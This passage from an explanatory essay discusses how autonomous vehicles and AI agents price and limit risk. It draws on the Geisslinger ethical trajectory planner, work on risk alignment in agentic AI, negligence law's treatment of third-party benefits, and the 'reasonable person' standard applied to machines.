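3. It gives each path in the best available level a cost.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then plans again.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, which gives the probability. The harm depends mainly on how much the collision would change each person's speed:

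Δv = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mass and speed of the road user in question, m₂ and v₂ are those of the other, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. Curves fitted to US crash records convert this change into harm, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The model does not include age or gender.

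The maximum acceptable risk is the limit. In one illustration, overtaking two cyclists would be too risky, so the car stays behind them. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and considers only risk. It can therefore still choose a path when no option is safe enough, unlike a courier with failed brakes and a rigid 1 percent limit. It never exceeds the limit just to arrive sooner, even if the passenger is on the way to hospital.

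Below the limit, the planner adds the costs of risk, delay and discomfort. The cost of risk combines four principles:

- **Total risk.** The planner averages the risk over all road users, which favours the path with the lowest total.
- **Equality.** It adds a cost for differences in risk between people.
- **The worst-off.** It adds a cost for the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely that harm is.
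- **Responsibility.** It gives less weight to the risk of someone who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

Because the risk is averaged over all road users, a 1 percent risk to one cyclist raises the average by 0.5 percentage points when there are two road users and by 0.1 when there are ten. The cost of delay stays the same, so the car may take more risk with the same cyclist on a busier street. The formula for responsibility in the 2022 version, by contrast, sums the discounts without averaging them. As a result, with four road users and a discount of one half, increasing the responsible person's risk would lower that part of the cost, which Geisslinger and colleagues say the formula should prevent.

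They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the new planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, with a similar risk to the car itself. The simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, but there were few to compare, and the total harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners.

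The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the test. They gave the principles equal weights as an example and recommended no value for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They tested the planner as a whole, so the results don't separate the effect of the limit from that of the price. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) said in a statement accompanying publication that the next step was to test the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

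The limit also applies to each planned manoeuvre separately, so a car that makes thousands of manoeuvres can stay within it every time and still build up a large total risk over a year, as the courier did under a per-trip limit.

### Who sets the price

Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, but also think users should have some choice. These aims can conflict, because a passenger who sets the weights decides how much danger a cyclist faces, and they cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs.

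*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two kinds of AI agent: a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude to risk, and an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer fixes or tightly restricts. In the paper's example, Nate would take a 50 percent chance of a table at an excellent restaurant, while Kate prefers a guaranteed table at a mediocre one. A proxy agent suits that choice because they bear the consequences themselves. The courier's customers would be choosing a risk for pedestrians, so there is a stronger case for a price on harm that customers can't change.

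A price per expected injury also allows only a neutral attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with bets that have the same expected value of 4.5, including a coin toss to win 10 or lose 1 and another to win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. Hardly anyone would regard these two as equivalent. Similarly, the courier loses 25 points for either five road trips or one bus-lane trip, although only the bus-lane trip could injure 50 people at once. A designer who cares about the difference can add a limit on the worst cases or put the price on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead of on expected injuries.

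The designer also cannot simply work out the right price from people's choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same trade, giving up an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and no fixed values for the sums of money explain why people refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second. A price estimated from one kind of choice may therefore fail to predict what people choose in another.

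### Whose benefits count

The price also has to be compared with the right benefit. Perry (2024) points out that the traditional negligence test leaves out benefits to third parties. Suppose slowing a bus would cost $50 directly and reduce the risk to pedestrians by $500. The test then requires the driver to slow down. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, the delay also costs patients $480 worth of care. The full cost is $530, so slowing down does more harm than good.

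A courier rewarded only for what customers pay has the same defect, because the patient waiting for blood may not be the customer. The designer can include the patient's benefit in the reward, but then has to measure it.

Adding up everyone's benefits also allows many small gains to offset one serious harm. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* notes that lawyers rarely explain why courts should compare the sum of the burdens with the sum of the losses when both fall on many people. At a price of 1,000 points per injury, a thousand slightly earlier lunches make up for one injured pedestrian, even though each customer gains at most a warmer meal and the pedestrian may lose the use of a leg. The equality and worst-off principles in the car planner are meant to account for this, but their weights are also prices that somebody has to choose.

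### What replaces the law-abiding person

Under the Code, recklessness involves a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding person in the actor's situation. Ashton asks whether a machine should instead be compared with a "reasonable algorithm". A courier robot may brake faster than any human driver and still fail to recognise a child in a costume, so a human standard could be too lenient about its braking and too demanding about its recognition.

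Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that developers should train and test AI systems against the standard that courts already apply to people. Rane stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. The difference matters for the car planner because Geisslinger and colleagues suggest using human drivers' current safety record as a first guide to the maximum acceptable risk. That record includes accidents caused by drunk and distracted drivers. Geisslinger and colleagues expect the public to demand a much safer car, but a court might demand one even if the public didn't.

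To compare a machine with a person who knew of a risk, courts also have to decide what the machine foresaw. Ashton notes that jurors have to infer what a defendant foresaw from words and actions, whereas an investigator with access to an algorithm may be able to read its predictions directly. However, many agents are model-free, meaning they learn which actions score well without predicting what those actions will lead to. An agent trained on a single score of reward minus λ times cost may contain no separate estimate of harm. If the agent instead learns expected reward and expected cost separately, the investigator can at least see its estimate of average harm, but can't tell whether that average reflects one likely injury or a remote chance of fifty.
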